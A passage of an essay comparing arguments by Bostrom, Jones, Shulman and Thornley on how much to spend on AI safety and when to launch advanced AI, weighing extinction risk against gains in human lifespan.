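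Others question the benefits. They say the technology might lengthen only the lives of those who control it, or leave many people in a condition worse than death, which the model doesn't include. They also point to other possible ways to live longer, such as research on ageing, ordinary medical uses of AI, and preserving bodies or brains for later revival. Bostrom does consider better medicine, noting that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch and run less risk of dying in the meantime than they now run in ten. But he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap in the surgery comparison, since a patient would want to know about alternative treatments before agreeing to an operation that might kill her.

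### The same deaths, different conclusions

Jones starts from the price that people put on small risks, as do Shulman and Thornley, while Bostrom starts from how many years people have left, given ordinary causes of death. All of them can reach their main conclusions without giving any weight to future generations. Jones must also assume that AI is dangerous enough, and safety spending effective enough, to justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley can assume much less danger, because they think much cheaper precautions would work. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the premise that success would multiply the human lifespan by 35 and that there is no other good way to achieve this.

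Bostrom asks when to launch, while the other two ask how much to pay for safety, so his argument does not rebut theirs. His premise that a successful launch would greatly lengthen lives strengthens their case. If people have 40 years left, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to average life expectancy. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, making that launch one percentage point safer adds 14 years. Anyone who expects these longer lives therefore has far more reason than Jones's typical American to pay for the research that would make them likely.
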